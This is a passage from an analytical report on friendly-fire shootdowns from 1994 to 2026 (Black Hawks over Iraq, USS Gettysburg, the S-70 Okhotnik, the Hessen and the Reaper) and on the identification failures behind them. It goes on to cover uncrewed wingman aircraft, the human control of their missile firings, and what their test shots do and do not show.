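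The F-15 pilots did not expect to meet friendly aircraft. Each day fighters searched the zone with radar before other aircraft were allowed in. The daily flight order listed the Black Hawks "as required" instead of giving times, because their schedule was uncertain. When the pilots detected two slow aircraft, they interrogated them by IFF and reported getting no lasting reply.

The crew of an AWACS radar plane over Turkey knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and the plane's equipment was receiving their IFF replies. According to a replay of its tapes, the replies began intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent, and then continued without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The fighter pilots had twice told the AWACS about unknown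 radar contacts, but nobody aboard told them that friendly helicopters were there.

#### Why the F-15s got no reply

The helicopters could reply in Modes 1, 2 and 4. The operation used one Mode 1 code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it, and the helicopters were still using the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the F-15s had received no Mode 1 reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code.

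That conclusion was mistaken. An Air Force task force later reviewed the settings the lead pilot testified he had used. On some of the attempts, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code, and the helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct anyway. GAO agreed with the task force. Why the F-15s displayed nothing remains unexplained.

The encrypted Mode 4 is harder to explain. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that the first interrogation had produced a positive Mode 4 reply. Nine days later, the pilot testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. If the first statement is right, the pilot briefly had the strongest evidence of friendship that IFF can provide and discounted it. The physical evidence does not settle the matter. The lead F-15 passed its tests. The wingman's equipment failed to display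 Mode 4 signals in one test, but a laboratory later found no fault that would have affected its performance. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working.

#### Three seconds of looking

The rules required the pilots to identify the helicopters by eye, so each made a single pass. The lead pilot's look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds" and the wingman's, from further away, 2 to 3 seconds. The accident board thought they probably could not have seen any markings at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, and the pilots mistook the helicopters for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that carry weapons in the same place. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag, but assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

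The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "Tally two", and later explained that this meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have taken it as agreement. An officer who examined the charges against the wingman thought instead that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered. On either account, the wingman did not independently confirm the identification. Similarly, the second Patriot battery in 2003 added confidence but no independent evidence.

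#### Who could have stopped it

The AWACS controllers could have answered either of the pilots' reports. The AWACS also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who represented the operation's air commanders and had authority to call off an engagement. Pilots had to tell this officer when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, a rule that officials said was meant to slow things down. The F-15 pilots did not do so. The officer overheard the interception anyway, but was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap and testified to having no idea the pilots would react so quickly.

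This safeguard had worked about a week earlier. Another officer in the same post had ordered F-15s to break off from an Iraqi aircraft that turned out to be outside the no-fly zone. The pilots ignored several calls before complying, and the director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final. The accident board did not know about that instruction. It also repeated as fact a former commander's testimony that the officer had no decision-making authority, although it had collected better evidence that this was untrue.

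The F-15 pilots could also have waited, because the helicopters posed no threat to them. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, believed that a missile was about to hit them. The mission director said the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone. The lead pilot said he stayed high and looked only briefly because of the risks of ground fire, hitting the ground and attack by other aircraft. Two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later, and the task force commander suspected that the F-15 pilots also hurried because they resented that their F-16 rivals had scored the operation's only kill. GAO found it hard to predict whether a direct call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome.

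Two trained pilots, not software, labelled the Black Hawks hostile. They did so in daylight, after another aircraft on their own side had received friendly replies. Afterwards commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. They also required a confirmed Mode 4 check before any aircraft entered the zone. The Royal Air Force later recommended a similar check after losing its Tornado.

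### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg is a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, so it is more like Patriot than a fighter is. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it was running air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As the carrier's F/A-18s came back to land, the cruiser fired at two of them. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the missile fired at the second jet missed.

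The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Most of the detail below comes from journalists who read it.

#### The identity information

Link 16 should have shown the aircraft as friends. According to Air Force Times, the link failed at about 6 p.m. GMT on 21 December and returned just after 9 p.m. The cruiser opened fire more than two hours later, at 11:25 p.m. GMT (already 22 December in the Red Sea), so the outage alone cannot explain what the crew saw when they fired. But the link had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigators also listed a fault in the messages that aircraft send to report their position and identity.

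The cruiser's IFF was in worse condition. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members who described several intermittent faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The strike group had done essentially nothing about these faults. The people on watch that night did not know the IFF was not working.

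Unlike the Tornado, which probably could not reply, the F/A-18s may have been replying correctly to a ship that could not display the reply. A crew who believe their equipment works cannot tell the two faults apart. Checking the aircraft's transponder after take-off would catch only the first.

The radar picture was also patchy. The cruiser had to restrict its main radar until shortly before it fired because one of its helicopters was landing. The carrier's radar plane had radar trouble. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the crew was changing shifts at about the same time.

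#### How "unknown" became a missile

The Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes and did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some messages went unacknowledged as the jets headed home. Observers aboard the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed.

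The system then showed the two F/A-18s as "unknown". The crew thought no friendly aircraft were in the air and expected cruise missiles, so they took the jets for cruise missiles. Carrier defenders normally treat an unidentified approaching aircraft with suspicion, for the reasons the Office of Technology Assessment gave. A jet coming in to land also flies towards the ships, but the false belief about the landings led the crew to rule out this main innocent explanation. According to the published accounts, people seem to have misidentified the jets as missiles, whereas software made that error in the Tornado's case.

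The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group. The cruiser had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. Some sailors on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025).

#### Almost five minutes

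The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group also "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

Warnings came within a minute or so of the first launch. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had taken for a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire, hold fire or break off for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired its second missile 92 seconds after the first. An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it could have prevented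 the second launch. The investigators found that the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in to stop that launch. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18, but did not fire after somebody aboard the cruiser shouted "abort".

Accounts differ on why the second missile did not hit the jet. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it. The jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. If the crew are right about the cause, they escaped through luck and a burst of afterburner.

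#### People or equipment?

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not speak up firmly enough. It does not mention faulty equipment, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

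The summary is misleading without the equipment faults, just as Central Command's account of the Tornado was incomplete without Patriot's faults. The crew could not have spoken up about the broken IFF because they did not know it was broken. Still, the training failures were real. The strike group had operated with visible faults for weeks, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, much as Patriot crews were criticised. When the system showed no friends, the crew wrongly trusted that there were none, because they assumed that it was working and would have shown them.

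### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the same day, called it an "apparent friendly fire incident" and stated that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged what had happened, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

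Press reports attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles. The official statement is consistent with this but does not confirm it, since "air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground batteries.

If one pilot fired three times, the three losses probably followed from a single misidentification. If separate batteries fired, several crews made the same mistake, and investigators would want to know what misled them all. Independent transponder failures are an unlikely explanation, because three transponders rarely break at once. A fault that the jets shared, a problem on the shooter's side, or a decision to fire without interrogating would each fit better. These are inferences from limited facts, since the March statement did not cover what the shooter's IFF or datalink showed, who authorised the shots, or whether any American controller could have stopped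 them.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

Still less is public about the US Air Force F-16 that went down off the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment, issued on 6 December, was that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported a day earlier that investigators suspected friendly fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*.

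Central Command added that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and US forces in the area, and that a full investigation was under way. The pilot was in good condition. It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected.

As of 6 December, the public evidence establishes little more than that one American aircraft wrongly targeted another. As in the Gettysburg shootdown, friendly jets were in the air during an attack by drones and missiles. The investigation will have to determine whether the causes were also similar.

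### Why investigations cannot give a rate

Accident investigations cannot provide a false-hostile rate for any of these forces. The rate depends on a count of all the friendly aircraft examined, but investigations begin only after something has gone wrong, so they do not count the aircraft that were correctly identified and left alone.

Flight hours are a poor basis for calculating how often crews misidentify aircraft, as the 1994 operation shows. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that its crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident. Dividing one fatal engagement by 50,000 hours would not give an error rate for identification, because hours in the air are not identification decisions and most of them presumably involved no interception. On 13 April, the day before the shootdown, the same calculation would have given a rate of zero,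 although Black Hawk crews were already flying in the zone with the wrong code.

The count of friendly aircraft labelled hostile is incomplete too, because many near misses never become public. Central Command's first announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the cruiser had shot down. The Navy's findings on the missile that missed, and on the third jet the crew had targeted, came out almost a year later. They came out because the first missile had hit. If the crew had only tracked an F/A-18 as hostile for a minute and then corrected the error, there might have been no public investigation to record it.

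Finding a fault in an accident also doesn't show how dangerous that fault is. An official who took part in the Air Force's disciplinary inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes behind the Black Hawk shootdown. To judge their importance, we would need to know how many of them people also made on days without a shootdown. The wrong Mode 1 code was evidently in use on such days too. The Gettysburg's IFF problem extended across the fleet. Over 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and as far as is publicly known, most of them never fired at a friendly jet. The fault may have greatly increased the danger, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how many nights passed uneventfully despite it.

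The published findings are also incomplete, partly by design. The US military promises confidentiality to witnesses in safety investigations so that they will admit mistakes, and the services restrict what they release. In 1994 the Secretary of Defense ordered a more public form of inquiry, and the safety investigation that had just started was discontinued. The Naval Safety Command's online reading room lists "None" under its heading for redacted safety investigation reports.

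The more public inquiries have other gaps. They are meant partly to gather evidence for lawsuits and discipline, which draws attention to who broke which rule. Of the four reports the Navy released about the Truman's deployment, it redacted the Gettysburg report most heavily, withholding names, punishments and many of the conclusions. The Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases over the Black Hawks. Published findings can also be wrong. The Black Hawk accident board heard 137 witnesses in its 42 days but misread the IFF evidence, and the error came to light only because others reviewed its work.

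### Causes that recur

Investigations found many of the Patriot failures in shootdowns involving quite different weapons, including missing IFF replies, poor sharing of information and supervisors who stepped in too late. The published findings on those shootdowns do not report software falsely labelling an aircraft as a missile, or a launcher firing as soon as someone readied it. The 1994 case also shows that having time to think does not prevent a shootdown if nobody uses that time.

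The table covers only incidents with published findings on causes, so it omits Kuwait and the F-16.

| Cause | Black Hawks, 1994 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Also in the 2003 Patriot cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable IFF reply reached the shooter | Yes, reason never established | Yes, faults in the ship's own system | Yes, for the Tornado |
| Information that could have corrected the mistake did not reach the shooter or went unused | AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies | Others in the strike group knew enough to intervene | Yes, the Tornado battery was poorly connected |
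| Shooter did not expect friendly aircraft | Flight times missing from the daily order | Crew thought all jets had landed | Not a main finding |
| Someone with authority did not stop the attack in time | Officer aboard the AWACS | Strike group's admiral, for the second shot | Disputed, for the F/A-18 |
| Software labelled the friend a missile | No | Not reported; tracks shown as "unknown" | Yes, for the Tornado; disputed for the F/A-18 |

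## When the friendly aircraft fired on has no crew

On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57 stealth fighter, shot down an S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a Russian uncrewed combat aircraft built to fly with the Su-57. This is the closest public case to an air force shooting down its own uncrewed wingman. It was friendly fire only if the pilot mistook the drone for an enemy, and the pilot may have destroyed it knowing what it was.

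### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

The S-70 weighs more than 20 tonnes and is as big as a fighter, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The Russian defence ministry has said that it flies ahead of the Su-57 and sends the pilot what its sensors detect. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) cites 2021 reports that the ministry planned to attach S-70s to Su-57 squadrons, perhaps one to each.

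People on the ground near Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held city in the Donetsk region, filmed the two aircraft's vapour trails. According to Kyiv Post's description of the footage, the fighter flew close behind the drone for several seconds. Then a puff of smoke appeared at the fighter, a missile hit the drone and the fighter turned away. The falling wreckage destroyed a house.

Photographs of the wreckage confirm that the drone was an S-70, but the type of fighter is less certain. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, wrote that the video did not establish the type. Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel with close ties to the Russian air force, called the fighter an Su-57. The British defence ministry did not address the type when it commented on the incident, according to Business Insider's *Russia shot down one of its own rare combat drones* (2024).

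### Lost control or mistaken identity

Most analysts think that Russia lost control of the S-70 and destroyed it so that Ukraine could not capture it. Kostina and Kizilov (2024) report in *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* that UK Defence Intelligence reached this view ten days after the incident, and thought the Russians had probably tried everything to regain control and waited until the last moment to fire. A former senior US Air Force official gave much the same account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, and added that the two aircraft were clearly not on a teaming mission. The official thought the Russians had sent the Su-57 to shoot the drone down.

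Unnamed Russian defence officials also blamed a malfunction, telling Russian news channels that the drone had failed during a test flight and that the accompanying fighter had shot it down for safety reasons. Their account is incomplete at best, because the wreckage included part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission. The bomb does not rule out a malfunction, since Russia often tests new equipment in combat.

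In the rival account, the pilot mistook the drone for an enemy. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 6, 2024* (2024) found that Russian commentators disagreed over whether the shootdown was accidental or deliberate. A Russian Telegram channel gave the most specific account of an accident, saying that a datalink failed and the drone then appeared hostile, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024). Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, said early on that Russia seemed to have shot the drone down accidentally, according to EurAsian Times' *BIG SHOCK! Russian Su-57 “Shoots Down” Its Buddy Hunter S-70 Okhotnik* (2024).

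The video makes deliberate destruction seem more likely than misidentification. The fighter was close behind a very large flying wing, and Ukraine is not known to operate anything that looks like one. The fighter had also flown into heavily defended airspace, a strange risk for one of Russia's few Su-57s unless the pilot had a pressing reason to follow this particular aircraft. Still, pilots can misidentify aircraft even at close range, as the F-15 pilots over Iraq did in 1994. The footage also starts only seconds before the shot, so it does not show how the two aircraft came to be together.

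Some other evidence is weaker than it looks. Russian bloggers claimed that an Iskander ballistic missile later struck the crash site to keep the wreckage from Ukrainian specialists, but the Institute for the Study of War could not verify this. Even if the claim is true, Russia would have had the same reason to destroy the wreckage after an accident. The Russian officials' account is also not impartial. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Oct. 4-7, 2024 (as of 10:30 a.m. UTC+3)* (2024) noted that many had expected Russia to say it had shot down its own malfunctioning drone, because losing it to a Ukrainian aircraft would have hurt Russian prestige.

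Both accounts could also be partly right. If the drone's datalink failed, its operators might have lost control of it and Russian forces might have stopped receiving its position and identity. Those forces could then have sent a pilot after an unidentified aircraft without knowing it was the missing drone. No public evidence shows that this happened, but because it is possible, proof of a lost link would not establish why the pilot fired.

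The likelier explanation is that Russia deliberately destroyed the drone after losing control of it, but this has not been established. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) presented the loss of control as fact less than three weeks after the incident. Yet the well-connected Fighterbomber could only list possible causes and call for a thorough investigation. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s $15 million stealth drone is back*, the cause was still a closely held secret in Moscow about 15 months later. Satellite images showed that Russia had resumed work on the S-70 in 2025, at a test centre far from the front. Nothing public shows whether the drone's transponder was working or whether the fighter interrogated it.

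### Friendly but out of control

If the Russians knew they were shooting at their own drone, this was not friendly fire. They had identified it correctly, and the failure was in the drone or its radio link, so better IFF would not have saved it.

Shooting down a stray drone is also fairly ordinary. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) describes self-destruct devices and fighters on standby as normal precautions, and says the United States had to shoot down its own stray drones several times during the "Global War On Terror". Counting such cases as friendly fire would make identification look worse than it is. But leaving out every shootdown that an air force calls deliberate could hide real errors, because an air force embarrassed by a mistake could say it had lost control of the drone.

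A crewed aircraft that gives correct IFF replies is usually under friendly control, because it normally has a friendly pilot aboard. A drone that has stopped responding to its operators could also give correct replies, because its transponder can keep working when the aircraft no longer obeys commands. The replies would look the same whether the loss of control was caused by a broken part, jamming or an adversary's tampering with the software.

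If such a drone turns towards a friendly ship while its track is still labelled friendly, the label is correct, but the ship's crew cannot tell from it whether the drone will turn away. They would have to learn from the drone's operators that something was wrong, and the operators would have to notice the problem and know which ships and batteries to warn.

Uncrewed wingmen make this harder because their operators may not expect to be in constant contact. If a remotely piloted aircraft loses its radio link, its pilot can no longer fly it. A wingman with mission autonomy software may be able to keep following its last orders, so losing contact does not by itself mean that it has abandoned them. Someone has to decide how far, and for how long, it may depart from those orders before a friendly pilot shoots it down.

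### The Hessen and the American Reaper

The German frigate Hessen fired on an American drone that was apparently under control the whole time but did not identify itself. The frigate had just arrived in the Red Sea in February 2024 to join Operation Aspides, a European Union mission protecting merchant ships from the Houthis. Its crew detected the drone, failed to identify it and fired two long-range SM-2 missiles, which both missed. The drone, a remotely piloted US MQ-9 Reaper used for surveillance and attack, continued its mission undamaged.

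A US defence official confirmed the targeting to Sprenger (2024) and dated it 27 February. The German ministry dated it 26 February, according to DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024). Other German accounts put it a day or two earlier.

A German official quoted in Bruxelles2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) said that the Reaper's IFF transponder was off and that nobody had told the allied operations centres about the flight. The Hessen's crew tried to call the drone and asked allies in the area whether it was theirs, without success. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* cites a Der Spiegel report that the Reaper belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. It adds that the task forces in the region did not appear to have a unified command.

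This could explain why asking did not help. An ally's answer of "not ours" is useful evidence only if the ally knows about every friendly aircraft nearby. marineforum's *Hesse" on fire* (2024), an article in a German naval magazine, suggests that the American unit either lacked a clear picture or was not supposed to have one because the drone was flying for "another agency". It adds that in some operations US ships do not share their datalink picture with allies outside a small intelligence-sharing group.

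The crew nevertheless treated the failure to identify the drone as grounds to fire. German officials told DW (*Red Sea crisis*, 2024) that the crew detected the object, received no IFF signal, checked with allies, got no answer or a negative one, and classified it as hostile. The crew had some reason for caution, as 15 merchant ships were nearby, and a day or so later the frigate shot down two drones that the Germans attributed to the Houthis. But the Reaper was passing the Hessen, at less than 500 kilometres per hour according to marineforum, rather than flying directly at it.

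The head of the German navy, Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, called the engagement "textbook" and said he would have done the same in the commander's place. If he is right that the crew followed the procedure, the procedure allowed them to fire on an allied aircraft. A ministry spokesman said the navy had corrected the weakness, but he may have meant only the radar fault that made the missiles miss. Repairing the radar without improving coordination would make the next such mistake more likely to destroy the aircraft.

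### The border drone in Texas

On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. Funk and Toropin (2026), citing lawmakers' statements, reported that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The incident is a clear example of one part of a government failing to recognise another's drone, although it involved neither a combat aircraft nor a war zone.

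CBP had not told the Pentagon that it was flying the drone, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site citing officials' statements to The New York Times. This seems to have been the main failure. *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone* (Quesada, 2026) quotes an official statement that described the drone as "operating within military airspace". If both are correct, the military had some reason to be suspicious, although a call to CBP might have resolved the matter. It is unclear whether the drone had a working transponder or whether anyone interrogated it.

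The military must formally notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace. Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) cites people familiar with the episode as saying that the Pentagon also had not coordinated properly with the FAA. Such coordination helps protect other aircraft, but notifying the FAA would have prevented the shootdown only if someone there had known about the CBP flight and passed that on.

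OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that CBP had itself fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss two weeks earlier without hitting a target, though DroneXL says the laser shot down metallic balloons. The FAA closed El Paso's airport for several hours in response. The military and CBP both used such lasers in the same area, but they had not made sure that each knew when the other was flying.

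Democrats in Congress called for an inspector general's investigation. In April 2026, the FAA and the Pentagon announced that a safety assessment had found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That finding does not address how the laser's operators will recognise a friendly drone.

### Whether an empty cockpit makes it easier to fire

People can be expected to fire more readily at uncrewed aircraft, because shooting down a friendly one by mistake seems less bad, so they need less evidence that the aircraft is hostile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a ship's captain thinks that letting an attacker through would be as bad as shooting down a friendly crewed aircraft. If those are the only harms to weigh, the captain should fire once the approaching aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. If the aircraft is known to be uncrewed, and the captain considers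 the loss of a friendly drone only a tenth as bad, the same reasoning favours firing at anything with more than about a 9 percent chance of being hostile.

The effect is clearest when forces destroy their own aircraft on purpose. Commanders can plan to shoot down a drone that loses its radio link because nobody is aboard, but they would be very unlikely to plan the same for a crewed fighter with a broken radio.

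It is much harder to tell whether the lack of a crew influenced the shots in the Red Sea and Texas. German officials described the Hessen's target as a drone, so the ship's crew may have known that a mistake would not kill a pilot. But they also feared an attack on the ships around them, and no public account explains how they weighed the two. Later comments, such as marineforum's relief that no one had died, do not show what anyone was thinking before the launch.

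Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect from any of the three incidents. They could do so by showing air defence crews identical radar tracks, telling some crews that the aircraft was crewed and others that it was uncrewed, and comparing how often and how quickly they fired.

An air force may also take more risks with an uncrewed aircraft. The War Zone noted that the S-70 is less risky to operate near the front because it has no pilot. An air force that thinks this way will send its drones more often into places where nervous defenders are likely to meet them.

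A defender's belief that nobody is aboard can also be wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew in 2024 both thought they were firing at missiles. They had urgent reasons to shoot, so the cases do not show that they fired because they thought nobody was aboard. But a large uncrewed wingman may be hard to distinguish from a fighter on radar. If defenders become quicker to fire at what they take to be drones, they will also endanger crewed aircraft that they mistake for drones.

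## What wingman programmes have disclosed and demonstrated

Turkey, Australia and the United States have all test-fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed wingmen since December 2025. Most public information about these aircraft comes from air forces and manufacturers, who choose what to announce. They have said more about flying and shooting than about telling friends from enemies.

### The aircraft

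The US Air Force has two types of wingman, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). They are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 and wants at least 500 by 2032 (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026). Officials put the price at about a third of an F-35A's, or about $28 million (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The aircraft's main job will be air-to-air combat, where friendly and enemy aircraft may be mixed together.

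A ground station controlled the YFQ-42A on its first flight in August 2025, while Anduril's YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously from the start. Pilots in nearby crewed fighters are meant to command both aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. One YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in spring 2026, and the type did not fly for about a month afterwards.

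The U.S. Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. It owns a common architecture, a set of rules for how the software connects to the aircraft, so that it can use software from several companies. In February 2026 it was testing software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42 and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44. By July Anduril was competing with both. Having several suppliers makes test results harder to interpret, because a wingman that performed well with one company's software may handle tracks differently with another's.

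The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, is not officially part of the American programme. Turkey's Kizilelma is a jet drone that resembles a fighter.

### Who decides to fire

In its July 2026 press release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promised that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator would decide whether to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

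These two statements are compatible. A person could order an attack on one particular aircraft, and the software could then fly into position and launch the missile at the right moment, so a human would still approve each shot. But the release does not define "parameters", and the word could also mean something much broader, such as any aircraft labelled hostile in a certain area during the next ten minutes, which would be close to machine selection of targets.

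If the operator has to approve each target, someone has at least considered the track of a friendly pilot with a dead transponder before the missile launches. When the operator approves an area instead, that pilot could fly into it after the order and be shot down without anyone having looked at the track.

The Air Force's promise also covers only the decision to release a weapon. It does not specify whether a person or the software labels the target hostile, and a wrong label from software misled the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

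### Four missile firings

The firings in Turkey and Australia came first, both in December 2025 (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). The American missile, the AIM-120, is radar-guided and can hit aircraft far beyond where a pilot could see them.

| Date | Aircraft | What it fired | Target | Who ordered the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kizilelma | Two Turkish Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target | A physical target drone | Not covered in Trevithick's account |
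| Later in December 2025 | MQ-28 | An AIM-120, which successfully engaged the target | A physical, jet-powered target drone | Not covered in Trevithick's account |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | An AIM-120 | A simulated aircraft | A human operator |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | An AIM-120, from an internal weapons bay | A simulated aircraft | A human operator, under Air Force policy |

Anduril has given the fullest account of how one of these shots came about. A YFQ-44A flew over the Mojave Desert on 10 July, the date given in the caption of the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". A person therefore chose to attack this target, but Shushnar's statement does not cover where the track came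 from or who had identified it.

The target's identity can hardly have been in doubt, though, because the target was "digital" and whoever set up the simulation knew what the track was supposed to represent. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target". There was no real aircraft for its radar seeker to detect, so it was presumably following simulated data, but Wilsbach declined to give details.

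(Breaking Defense called the missile a live munition, while an Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) called it inert. Both may be right, since an inert missile can have a working rocket motor and no explosive warhead.)

The YFQ-42A test also used a digital target, Stassis (2026) reported in Military Times on 1 December. It took place over the China Lake range in California, according to D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Testers had already flown the aircraft with inert missiles to see how it handled and check that it carried out an operator's commands precisely.

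The Turkish and Australian tests were harder in one respect, because the missile had to find a real target drone and get close enough to destroy it. They were probably no harder as tests of identification, because the testers had designated the drone as the enemy in advance.

To find out whether a wingman would avoid attacking friendly aircraft, testers would have to include some in the test. They might mix crewed fighters, other wingmen, an airliner and an aircraft with a broken transponder, without telling the operator or the software which was which, and count how many friendly aircraft were labelled hostile. The Air Force's July release and the reports by Trevithick and Rogoway describe no such test, and they mention no friendly, neutral or unidentified aircraft among the possible targets, no failed IFF and no jamming.

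Leaving these out of a first missile firing is sensible, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder should not fly in front of an armed prototype. The Air Force also had good reason to choose secluded airspace. The services may have tested identification separately, in simulators or unannounced flights. But a missile firing with one known target provides no evidence about the false-hostile rate, however well the missile performs.

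### From flying alongside to taking orders

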